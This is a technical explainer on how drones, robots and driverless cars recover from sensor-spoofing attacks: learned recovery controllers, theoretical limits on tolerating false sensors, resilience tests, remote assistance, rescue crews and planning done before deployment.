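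#### Turning rules into a reward

Dash and colleagues train the controller by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and learns to choose those that earn a higher reward. The obvious reward, 1 for obeying a rule and 0 for breaking it, does not warn the controller as it approaches a limit or teach it to choose a small violation over a large one.

SpecGuard's reward changes gradually instead. For the obstacle rule, with a limit *τ* of 5 metres, the reward is 1 beyond the limit. At a shorter distance *d* it is

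2/(1 + e^(−*k*(*d* − *τ*))) − 1

where *k* sets how steeply the penalty grows. If *k* is 1, the reward is −0.46 at 4 metres and −0.91 at 2 metres. The controller learns to maximise the sum of the rewards for all the rules, so it can leave the planned path for a moment to avoid hitting a tree.

Even without an attack, controllers trained with the simple reward broke about 25% of the rules they were tested on, while those trained with the gradual reward broke none in 500 simulated flights for each version.

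#### Training against attacks

The controller first learns to fly without interference. It then trains against another program that chooses when and how strongly to falsify the sensor readings and earns a reward whenever the controller fails.

A false GPS signal can shift the robot's measured position by up to 50 metres, and training the controller against every possible shift would take too long. The software therefore reconstructs the robot's state with DeLorean's method before passing it to the controller. The controller then only has to learn to handle the much smaller errors that remain.

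Dash and colleagues tried one version that flies the drone all the time and another that takes over only after an alarm. The second needed about 5 hours of training instead of 20, recovered about three times as fast and broke slightly fewer rules. It is also easier to add to an existing drone because it leaves the usual controller in charge of normal flight.

#### Results

SpecGuard recovered the vehicle in 92.1% of simulated trips under sudden attacks, where recovery meant finishing the trip within 5 metres of the destination. The researchers report that it prevented rule violations in 87.5% of cases, though their detailed results imply 86.5% for sudden attacks and 85.2% for slow ones. The vehicle therefore still broke a rule in about one attack in seven or eight. None of those violations was a collision, and the vehicle never left the geofence or strayed more than 10 metres from its path.

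Slow attacks are harder because they resemble ordinary noise. These are the results for them:

| Method | Successful recoveries | Intended rule violations that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 90.4% | 14.8% |
| DeLorean | 43% | 69.5% |
| PID-Piper, which predicts the right motor commands | 39.75% | 70% |
| Choi and colleagues' virtual sensors | 35% | 81% |
| UnRocker, which cleans up the sensor signals | 17% | 86% |

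DeLorean's 43% comes from harder tests than the 92.5% that it achieved earlier on real vehicles. The earlier tests allowed an error of 10 metres and used routes without obstacles. SpecGuard's tests allowed half that error and included cities, parks and high-rise areas. Under sudden attacks, 81% of DeLorean's failed recoveries ended in a collision. A recovery method's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the route.

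SpecGuard needed both the rebuilt state and the learned controller to reach its full success rate. When the researchers used the drone's original controller instead, the success rate was only 45.8%, because that controller overreacts to errors in the rebuilt state. When they trained the learned controller without the rebuilt state, the success rate also fell to about half of SpecGuard's.

The researchers ran 20 trips with a real drone and 20 with a small real rover. The drone succeeded in 18 and the rover in all 20, with no crashes. With so few trips, the drone's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. SpecGuard used an extra 15.3% of processor time on the drone and 13.7% on the rover, about twice as much as DeLorean.

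### What the trials assumed

SpecGuard's main tests falsified readings from only one type of sensor at a time. Dash and colleagues argue that it is difficult to interfere with several sensors on a moving vehicle at once. They also ran 600 simulated flights with false GPS and gyroscope readings together, and SpecGuard failed to prevent violations in 24% of them, nearly twice the failure rate for one sensor. The DeLorean tests and those by Choi and colleagues included attacks on several types of sensor.

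The methods also assume that the attacker hasn't reached the software. SpecGuard runs in the trusted base and relies on other programs to detect the attack and identify the compromised sensor. If the diagnosis is wrong, SpecGuard rebuilds the robot's state from false readings. Its tests excluded attacks on lidar, radar and camera images.

As in the DeLorean tests, the researchers imitated most of the attacks in software. In their 2025 tutorial *Crash, Fail-safe, or Recover*, Dash and Pattabiraman explain that large tests with real attack equipment are impractical because they need expert operators and could damage vehicles or injure people. They present a tool that generates realistic attacks in software, which makes tests easier to repeat, but the results still depend on how well the imitated signals match real ones.

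The tutorial also excludes flaws in software and networks, as the 2024 work did, and leaves cameras, lidar and formal guarantees to future work. The lack of formal guarantees matters because SpecGuard is a trained neural network. In two further experiments, in surroundings unlike those it had trained in, the violation rate stayed at 12% to 14%. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the controller would behave in untested places or under untested attacks.

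### Choosing where to stop

SpecGuard tries to finish the trip, which may be the wrong aim for a drone under attack. To land early, the drone needs a site that is empty, within reach and large enough to allow for the error in its estimated position.

The drift calculation gives the required size. Suppose the delivery drone flies at 10 metres a second, then descends from 30 metres in 12 seconds by slowing down only near the ground. If it can measure only acceleration, with the same bias of 0.05 m/s², its sites need to be this large:

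| Distance to the site | Time until landing | Position error | Clear area needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly below | 12 s | 3.6 m | 7 m across |
| 100 m | 22 s | 12 m | 24 m across |
| 200 m | 32 s | 26 m | 51 m across |
| 400 m | 52 s | 68 m | 135 m across |
| 600 m | 72 s | 130 m | 260 m across |

A small roof 200 metres away is therefore no use to this drone, although a sports field might be. If the drone can still measure its speed to within 0.1 metres a second, the error at 600 metres is only about 7 metres, so a car park is large enough. A marker that the drone's camera can recognise would let it correct its position in the last few seconds.

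If an operator has measured and stored the sites before the flight, the drone needs only a simple calculation to find the nearest suitable one. But a stored site may be unsafe when the drone needs it. For example, a school playground may be suitable at night but dangerous at noon. An operator could partly solve this by storing the hours when each site is usable.

The site and the route to it should also be out of the attacker's reach. A drone receiving false GPS signals, for example, could favor a site behind a hill or a large building, where the attacker's signal is weaker.

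#### Letting a language model choose a roof

The 2025 proposal by Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues is to let a language model choose the site during the flight, subject to approval by a verifier that they had yet to build. In their example, the drone is above four buildings, two of them with crowded roofs. The software works as follows:

1. It draws a grid of coordinates over the camera image, so that the model can give exact positions.
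2. A separate program may mark people and buildings in different colours, because language models sometimes miss objects in images.
3. The model lists several possible landing zones, with coordinates and a reason for each. The software forces the answer into a fixed format that the next program can read.

The verifier could compare the size of the roof with the drone's position error without using the language model. A roof 15 metres across would fail if the drone could be 10 metres off when it lands. If the verifier rejects every suggestion, the drone should land at a stored site or where it is.

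Waiting for the model's answer also adds to the drone's position error, which doubles from 3.6 to 7.2 metres if the drone hovers for five seconds and then lands directly below. To shorten the wait, Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues use a small model and plan to reduce the precision of its arithmetic. Another solution would be to run the model throughout the flight, so that the drone could head for the latest approved site as soon as an alarm sounded. The drone would have chosen that site before the attack, but the choice could be out of date, so it would still have to check for people on the way down.

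The drone may have to change its target in the middle of recovery if people walk onto the landing site or the wind makes it unreachable. CySER lists two related open problems, which are how to adapt recovery to different circumstances and how to keep the robot stable if they change before recovery finishes. A simple precaution is to keep enough height and battery charge to reach a second site until the last few metres of the descent.

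## When the robot has no option left

The recovery methods described so far need some accurate sensors, enough time and a controller that the attacker hasn't reached. An attacker can take away any of these. Control theorists have worked out how many sensors a robot can lose before no software can determine its state.

### How many false sensors are too many

Suppose a drone has two height sensors and an attacker may control one of them. One reads 30 metres and the other 20. No program can find the true height from these readings alone, because either one could be false. If a third sensor also reads 30 metres, the true height is 30 metres, provided the attacker controls only one of the three.

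Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, derived the general rule for linear systems. They describe the machine as

*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*) and *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

where *x* is the state, *y* is the set of sensor readings and *e* is whatever the attacker adds to them. The equations leave out the robot's own commands, because the software knows those and can allow for them. The attacker controls up to *q* sensors, always the same ones, and can make them read anything. The software doesn't know which sensors they are.

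A system is observable if its readings over time are enough to work out its whole state. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) prove in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* that, when up to *q* sensors are under attack, software can always recover the state if and only if the system stays observable after any 2*q* sensors are removed. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, still gives the condition in this form.

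The number is 2*q*, not *q*, because the attacker can make a false state look exactly as likely as the true one. Suppose states *a* and *b* would produce the same readings on all but 2*q* sensors. The drone is in state *a*, and the attacker makes *q* of those 2*q* sensors show what they would show in state *b*, while the other *q* still show *a*. The software would receive the same readings if the drone were in state *b* and the attacker had taken over the other *q* sensors, so more computing power can't tell the two cases apart.

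If one of three sensors is false, each sensor must provide enough information by itself. Three height sensors pass this test, but a mixed set may not. For example, a drone might measure its position with GPS and with a camera that recognises landmarks, but use a small radar that measures only its speed.

| Sensors removed | Sensor left | Is it enough to find position and speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar | GPS | Yes, because speed follows from changes in position |
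| GPS and radar | Camera | Yes, for the same reason |
| GPS and camera | Radar | No, because every starting position fits |

This drone fails the test, which requires a yes in every row. If GPS and the camera disagree by a steady 10 metres, the radar can't show which is wrong, because both positions change at the speed the radar measures. A sudden jump would reveal the false sensor, but an error that was present at take-off or grew slowly would not.

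Waiting for more data doesn't help much either. Fawzi and colleagues show that, without noise, the robot gains nothing from further readings once it has taken as many as there are quantities in its state, which is two in this example.

Recovery is impossible in general once the attacker controls half the sensors or more. A robot with three or four sensors can therefore tolerate at most one false sensor, a robot with five can tolerate two, and a robot with seven can tolerate three. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems reach this maximum, but "almost all" covers systems whose numbers have no special pattern, and the numbers that describe real robots have many. For example, a speed reading doesn't depend on position at all, so the number linking them is exactly zero, which is why the drone with the radar falls short of this maximum.

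The rule is based on the number of sensors and doesn't account for how much effort an attack takes. One transmitter can deceive three GPS receivers at once, so adding receivers of the same kind may give no extra protection.

In the DeLorean tests, a drone usually reached its destination with four types of sensor under attack. This is compatible with the limit because DeLorean starts from a stored record that it assumes is true, while the theorem assumes no knowledge of the starting state. Fawzi and colleagues mention that prior knowledge could narrow the possibilities, but they don't pursue it. DeLorean's advantage fades as its estimate drifts away from the record.

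The limit is stricter when actuators are attacked too. According to *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019), if *r* actuators and *s* sensors are false, the software must be able to find the robot's state with any 2*s* sensors removed and any 2*r* actuators pushing in unknown ways. Even then, knowing the state doesn't guarantee control of it. For example, if an attacker controlled all of a drone's motors, the drone could measure its fall perfectly but be unable to stop it.

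### Staying safe without knowing the exact state

A robot beyond this limit may still be able to avoid an accident. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, calculate every state that could explain the readings and look for a command that is safe in all of them. The list of possible states is finite if the system stays observable after the removal of any *q* sensors, and can be infinite if it does not. Full recovery requires the system to stay observable after the removal of any 2*q*. In the radar example, the list has two entries, the GPS position and the camera position.

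Suppose the drone is in a corridor 20 metres wide. GPS puts it 8 metres east of the centre line and the camera puts it 4 metres west. If it moves 2 metres west, it is 6 metres from the centre line according to either sensor, so it is inside the corridor whichever one is wrong. If the two positions were more than 20 metres apart, no move would put it inside the corridor according to both.

Sometimes the uncertainty doesn't matter. The same drone can keep to a speed limit without knowing where it is, because both possible states have the same speed. Tan and colleagues formalize this as a condition on safety rules that engineers can check before deployment. The rule has to give the same result for any two states that the attacker could make indistinguishable.

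A later paper, *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025), addresses the difficulty of computing the list of possible states. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to machines that a linear model doesn't describe well, but it replaces exact states with small regions around them.

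Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, reaches a similar conclusion about the Simplex design, where a monitor hands control from a complex controller to a simple one. The monitor needs only enough information to determine which side of the safety limit the machine is on, not the full state. The paper is about mobile phone networks, but the mathematics applies to any linear system. In the network Al-Eryani analysed, a monitor that needed the full state could tolerate one false measurement channel, one that only checked for an outage in each cell could tolerate two, and one that checked only the total load could tolerate three.

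Protecting a few sensors well may help more than adding many ordinary ones. When Al-Eryani assumed that the attacker couldn't influence three particular channels, the number of false channels that could be tolerated rose from two to all six of the others. The equivalent for a robot would be a few sensors inside a sealed case, wired directly to the monitor, whose readings together are enough to work out whatever the safety rule depends on.

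None of this helps against an attacker who changes the robot's real surroundings and leaves its sensors alone. Al-Eryani gives the example of a phone that accurately reports a bad signal its owner caused on purpose. Colledanchise describes a similar attack on a domestic robot, in which criminals keep moving cardboard boxes into its path until its detours lead it into an alley, where they steal it. Encrypting or authenticating the data would not help, because every reading is accurate.

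### After the recovery deadline

In the previous section's example, a drone accelerating towards a wall 40 metres away had about 5.2 seconds to start braking. If it starts after 5.5 seconds, it still hits the wall, but at 6.6 metres a second instead of the 12.6 it would reach without braking, and with about 27% of the energy. The CySER slides equate late recovery with no recovery, which is too strict for a collision.

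A recovery controller therefore needs a fallback goal for when its original one becomes impossible. If it searches only for routes that avoid every unsafe state, it will find none, and it may return no command at all unless its designers have planned for that. The controller should then look for the least harmful outcome, which usually means losing as much speed as possible and steering away from people.

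### When the attacker controls the motion software

A robot whose motion controller is compromised can switch to a separate one, as in the Simplex design. If the attacker has also compromised that controller, or the hardware and software that switch between the two, the robot no longer has a trusted base and can't rely on any of its programs.

The robot's own reports also become unreliable, because compromised software can report that everything is normal or raise an alarm when it suits the attacker. Combining defences helps only if they cover different weaknesses. Bulusu points out, for example, that a monitor checking whether a program follows its permitted path doesn't stop someone from deceiving the sensors.

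The remaining protections are those that work without software, such as a relay on the motor supply or a separate flight termination system. Low top speeds, weak motors and soft bodies also limit the damage if they are built into the hardware. An attacker can remove a software speed limit with one command, but can't make a small motor produce more power than its windings and battery allow.

### Actions that nobody can undo

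Colledanchise's mitigation strategies, including outside help, all assume that the robot's actions are reversible, by which he means that the robot or its rescuers can undo their effects on the robot and its surroundings in a finite number of steps. The assumption holds for a car that has driven into a ditch, because a crew can tow it out, but not for a robot that has cut someone's hand.

One of his invented cases shows that a robot can make an irreversible mistake without being hacked. A police drone searches an abandoned building, sees a woman shoot at a man with a rifle, and fires its Taser at her. The two are playing a game with toy guns, and no recovery afterwards would help her.

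Some attacks cause damage slowly, before anyone notices. In *A Formal Resilience Framework for Cyber-Physical Embodied Systems under Device-Level Cyberattacks*, Giaretta (2026) gives the example of Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges. It gradually wore the machines out by changing their rotor speeds for as little as 30 minutes a month. Resetting the software would not have repaired the rotors.

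The best defence against irreversible harm is to check before acting. A robot about to cut, pour, drop or release something can wait two seconds while a separate monitor confirms that no one is in the way. Waiting before every movement would be annoying, but few movements need the check. Whether an action is reversible also depends on where it happens. Someone can easily retrieve a parcel dropped on an empty lawn, but a parcel dropped on a cycle path may injure someone.

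The safety response may be irreversible. A drone that has stopped its motors at 30 metres can't undo that decision, so when an alarm is uncertain and there is time, the drone should choose a response it can reverse, such as slowing down or climbing.

### Deciding that recovery is impossible

A robot also has to recognise when it can't continue. Giaretta proposes three tests for this. The software first receives an estimate of how likely it is that an attacker has compromised each device on the robot. It labels each device as irrelevant, important or required for the current task and for keeping the robot undamaged. It lists a required device as compromised on weaker evidence than the others. In Giaretta's example, the estimated probability has to be above 0.4 for a required device and above 0.8 for the others.

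The tests are:

- **Tolerable disruption.** No required device is on the list.
- **Tolerable degradation.** The robot's performance score, between 0 and 1, is still above a set limit. The limit is stricter if a required device is on the list.
- **Available mitigation.** The software can isolate, repair or replace some of the listed devices so that the robot then passes both of the other tests.

Giaretta applies the tests to a small wheeled robot with eight cameras and four arms, which has to fetch a blue cube without hitting anything. The task requires one camera and one arm. If an attack disables two of the other cameras and one of the other arms, the robot passes the disruption test. It also passes the degradation test, with an assumed score of 0.95 against a limit of 0.75, so it carries on.

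If the attack also disables the required camera, the robot fails the disruption test, even though its assumed score of 0.9 is still above the stricter limit of 0.85. The software then isolates the camera and gives its job to one of the five that still work. The list no longer contains a required device, so the robot can continue. If it had no spare camera, it would have to enter a safe state or halt.

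#### Eight simulated attacks

Imrell, Miotto and colleagues (2026), in *RobResilience*, turned the tests into software and ran it on a simulated PR2, a full-size service robot with wheels and two arms. The robot had to drive to a target, or pick up a water bottle and carry it to a table. The performance score was

e^(−(*α*ᵣ*k*ᵣ + *α*ₒ*k*ₒ))

where *k*ᵣ is the number of compromised required devices, *k*ₒ is the number of other compromised devices, and each *α* sets how much one of them matters. With *α*ₒ at 0.2, for example, losing both arms gives a score of 0.67. The limit was 0.72, so the robot failed. Repairing one arm brought the score back above the limit.

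| Parts under attack | Required part affected? | Mitigation available? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms, with a small effect on the score | No | Not needed | Finished |
| Both arms, with a larger effect | No | No | Halted |
| Both arms, with a larger effect | No | Yes | Finished |
| Left wheels | Yes | No | Halted |
| Wheels, arms and grippers, in repeated attacks | Yes | Yes | Finished or halted, depending on which part of the paper is right |
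| Left wheels, with a small effect on the score | Yes | No | Halted, although the score was acceptable |
| Left wheels and left arm | Yes | No | Halted |
| Left wheels and left arm | Yes | Yes, for the wheels | Finished 1.8 seconds late |

The results show that the software follows its own rules, but they provide little evidence of how it would cope with a real attack. Imrell and colleagues set the detection thresholds to zero, so the detector never missed an attack, and they imitated attacks with simple messages such as one that stops a wheel. Every repair worked. They also assumed that the attacker couldn't reach the detector or the software that runs the tests. They acknowledge most of these limits and plan to study imperfect detection next.

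The scores also depend on numbers that someone has to choose. In the seventh scenario, losing the left wheels lowered the score less than losing an arm would, with *α* values of 0.15 and 0.2, even though the task required the wheels and not the arm. The disruption test detected the problem, but an operator who looked only at the score would underestimate it.

#### Halting is still the problem

The instruction to enter a safe state or halt works for the PR2 because the robot stands on wheels indoors and stays where it is when it stops. A drone in mid-air would already have failed to find a safe state, and it would fall if it halted. A car that halted in a fast lane would create the hazard that passengers in Wuhan faced. The three tests can show that a robot should give up its task, but not what it should do next.

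In the sixth scenario, the robot had lost a required part but could still move well enough, and it halted because the rules required it to. A drone in a similar condition might be unable to finish its delivery but still able to land.

Giaretta's labels depend on the task, so a simple improvement would be for the software to switch to an easier task and run the tests again. A delivery might require GPS, a camera, a gripper and all the motors, while landing in a nearby field might require only the motors, a gyroscope and a height sensor. A drone that had lost GPS and the camera would fail the tests for delivery but still pass those for landing. The robot should reach the final case only after it has failed the tests for every easier task, and the designers should decide in advance what it does then.

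### Remote assistance

When a robot has no onboard options left, it can ask for remote assistance, in which people at a distance advise or direct it. They may confirm that a junction is clear, suggest a route around an obstacle or, in some systems, steer the robot themselves.

Delay makes it hard to steer a fast-moving robot remotely. If video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator and commands take 0.1 seconds to return, a car at 30 metres a second travels 9 metres before it can respond to what the operator sees, and much further once human reaction time is included. Longer delays are acceptable when the operator only gives advice, but only if the robot can wait safely for it. Remote assistance therefore works best for a robot that has already stopped, and is little help to a falling drone.

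#### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a junction with dark signals as one where everyone must stop and take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests for confirmation arrived at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion, although nobody had attacked them.

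Each car behaved cautiously, and the sensors and driving software worked, but the staff could not keep up with the cars' requests. Suppose a company has 20 remote assistants who each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day with ten requests a minute, most of them would be idle. If a blackout raises the number to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a person.

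Halving the number of requests would clear that queue. Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is sensible for a blackout, but it would be risky if an attacker could send the cars a false report of a power cut, so the cars should still check that the lights in front of them are off.

More staff would also help, but they are expensive. Chinese guidance sets a minimum of one remote safety worker for every three cars, which limits the queue. If a whole fleet stops at once and each call takes five minutes, the last passenger waits ten minutes for a reply. At that ratio, a fleet of 2,500 cars would need 834 people on duty.

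An attacker could overload the staff on purpose. Jamming GPS on a few busy streets might make dozens of cars request help, and the one car the attacker has broken into would wait in the same queue. The company should therefore rank requests by possible harm rather than answer them in order. A car with a person in front of it, or one whose motion doesn't match its commands, should get help before a car that needs confirmation at a junction.

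#### Police and emergency responders

Police officers and firefighters may reach a stopped car before its company does, and they need a way to move it. In California, Assembly Bill 1777, which became law in 2024, has applied to driverless cars since 1 July 2026. Each car must have a two-way voice link so that responders beside it can talk to a remote operator, and the company must keep a phone line open for them. If emergency officials message the company to keep its cars out of an area, it has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

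These rules address malfunctions and blocked streets, and they fit an attack less well. The voice link may use the same connection that the attacker has cut. Because an official instruction reaches the whole fleet quickly, an attacker might also forge one to clear the robotaxis from a district or crowd them into the surrounding streets. The company has the same two minutes to check who sent the message, so officials and companies need to exchange keys or passwords in advance.

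### Rescue squads and hoax calls

If advice isn't enough, someone has to go to the robot. Colledanchise suggests a rescue squad of people or other robots to repair the robot on the spot or take it away. The robot, a bystander or another robot nearby could call the squad. He warns that this could lead to false alarms and hoax calls, with potentially dangerous consequences.

Even a simple hoax can work. If a city has ten crews and each callout takes 40 minutes, the crews can handle 15 calls an hour, so a person who makes 15 convincing fake calls an hour occupies all of them. Colledanchise describes a larger version, in which a criminal uses software to order 1,000 pizzas from 50 automated pizzerias, all for homes near a hospital at rush hour. The delivery robots carry out their orders correctly, and together they block the ambulances.

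The company shouldn't ignore doubtful calls either. A compromised robot may report that it is working normally, so a bystander's call could be the only accurate warning. The company should look for evidence from other sources, such as a second caller, a photograph or a nearby vehicle's camera. A single unconfirmed call might justify sending a crew, but it shouldn't be enough to stop the robot in traffic, because then anyone with a phone could stop a car.

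The rescuers also have to be genuine. In another of Colledanchise's examples, a local repairer fixes a domestic robot's arm and hides a device in its camera that steals its owner's data. A stranger in a reflective jacket with a laptop could do the same to a robot on a pavement. A robot should therefore let a visitor cut its power without a password, but require proof of identity before it accepts new software.

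Sending one robot to rescue another is risky. Colledanchise imagines malware that spreads whenever two robots of the same brand meet and infects all of them within a week. A rescue robot of the same model may have the same flaw, so it should tow or block the compromised robot without connecting to it.

### Help when the link or the fleet server is compromised

Most forms of help rely on parts that an attacker may control, so the robot and its operators need to know which ones remain.

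| What the attacker controls | What becomes unreliable | What can still help |
|---|---|---|
| The command link | Remote advice and remote stop commands | A second channel, or a person at the robot |
| The fleet server | Advice, updates and what the company's staff see on their screens | Crews and police whom staff reach by ordinary phone, or a person at the robot |
| The robot's onboard software | The robot's reports and calls for help | A separate alarm device, or a person with a hardware switch |

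A compromised fleet server is the most awkward case, because the company's staff may not realise that their own system has been attacked. Their screens could show a hundred cars working normally when those cars are stopped in the road. An attacker could also answer a car's request for help and tell it to cross a busy junction. A car's own safety checks should therefore be able to overrule remote advice. If a remote assistant says that the road is clear but the lidar detects a lorry, the car should stay where it is.

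A small distress beacon with its own battery and radio is a useful precaution. It would only transmit, so an attacker couldn't use it to send the robot commands. It would send the robot's location and a signed message warning people not to trust the robot's normal connection. As with the Alauda drone's kill switch, the link would run only one way, so the robot couldn't tell whether anyone had received the message. So it should keep repeating the message and also use a loudspeaker and lights to warn people nearby.

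A person standing beside the robot is often the most reliable help, provided the hardware lets them intervene. They may need to cut the power, release brakes that lock when the power goes, and push or tow the machine without starting its computer. A driverless car whose wheels can be released only through its software can block a lane for as long as the software keeps them locked. Clear instructions on the outside of the machine would let a police officer start these steps without waiting for a technician.

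### What to settle before deployment

Operators have to make most of these decisions before anything goes wrong. A drone that has lost track of its position and lost its link and two of its sensors can't work out what a town would consider an acceptable crash. Before the flight, the operator can divide the route into sections and choose a last action for each one. Over a river, the drone might stop its motors and open its parachute. Over a car park at night, it might descend slowly with its siren on. Over a school at midday, there may be no acceptable last action, in which case the route should go around it.

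The same planning can limit the number of robots in a difficult place. The ten recovery teams in the earlier Wuhan example could clear 30 cars an hour. If an operator with ten such teams promises to clear an elevated ring road within an hour, it should have no more than 30 cars on that road at a time. To put 100 cars there, the operator needs more teams, or cars that can leave the road without a connection.

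Somebody also needs the authority to order a flight termination. If a drone is drifting towards a crowd, a night-shift operator may have 20 seconds to decide whether to bring it down in a street, which is too little time to call a manager and a lawyer. The company should write down who may give the order, under what conditions, and who can do it if that person doesn't answer. It should rehearse the procedure with the normal server switched off, because that server may not be working during an attack.
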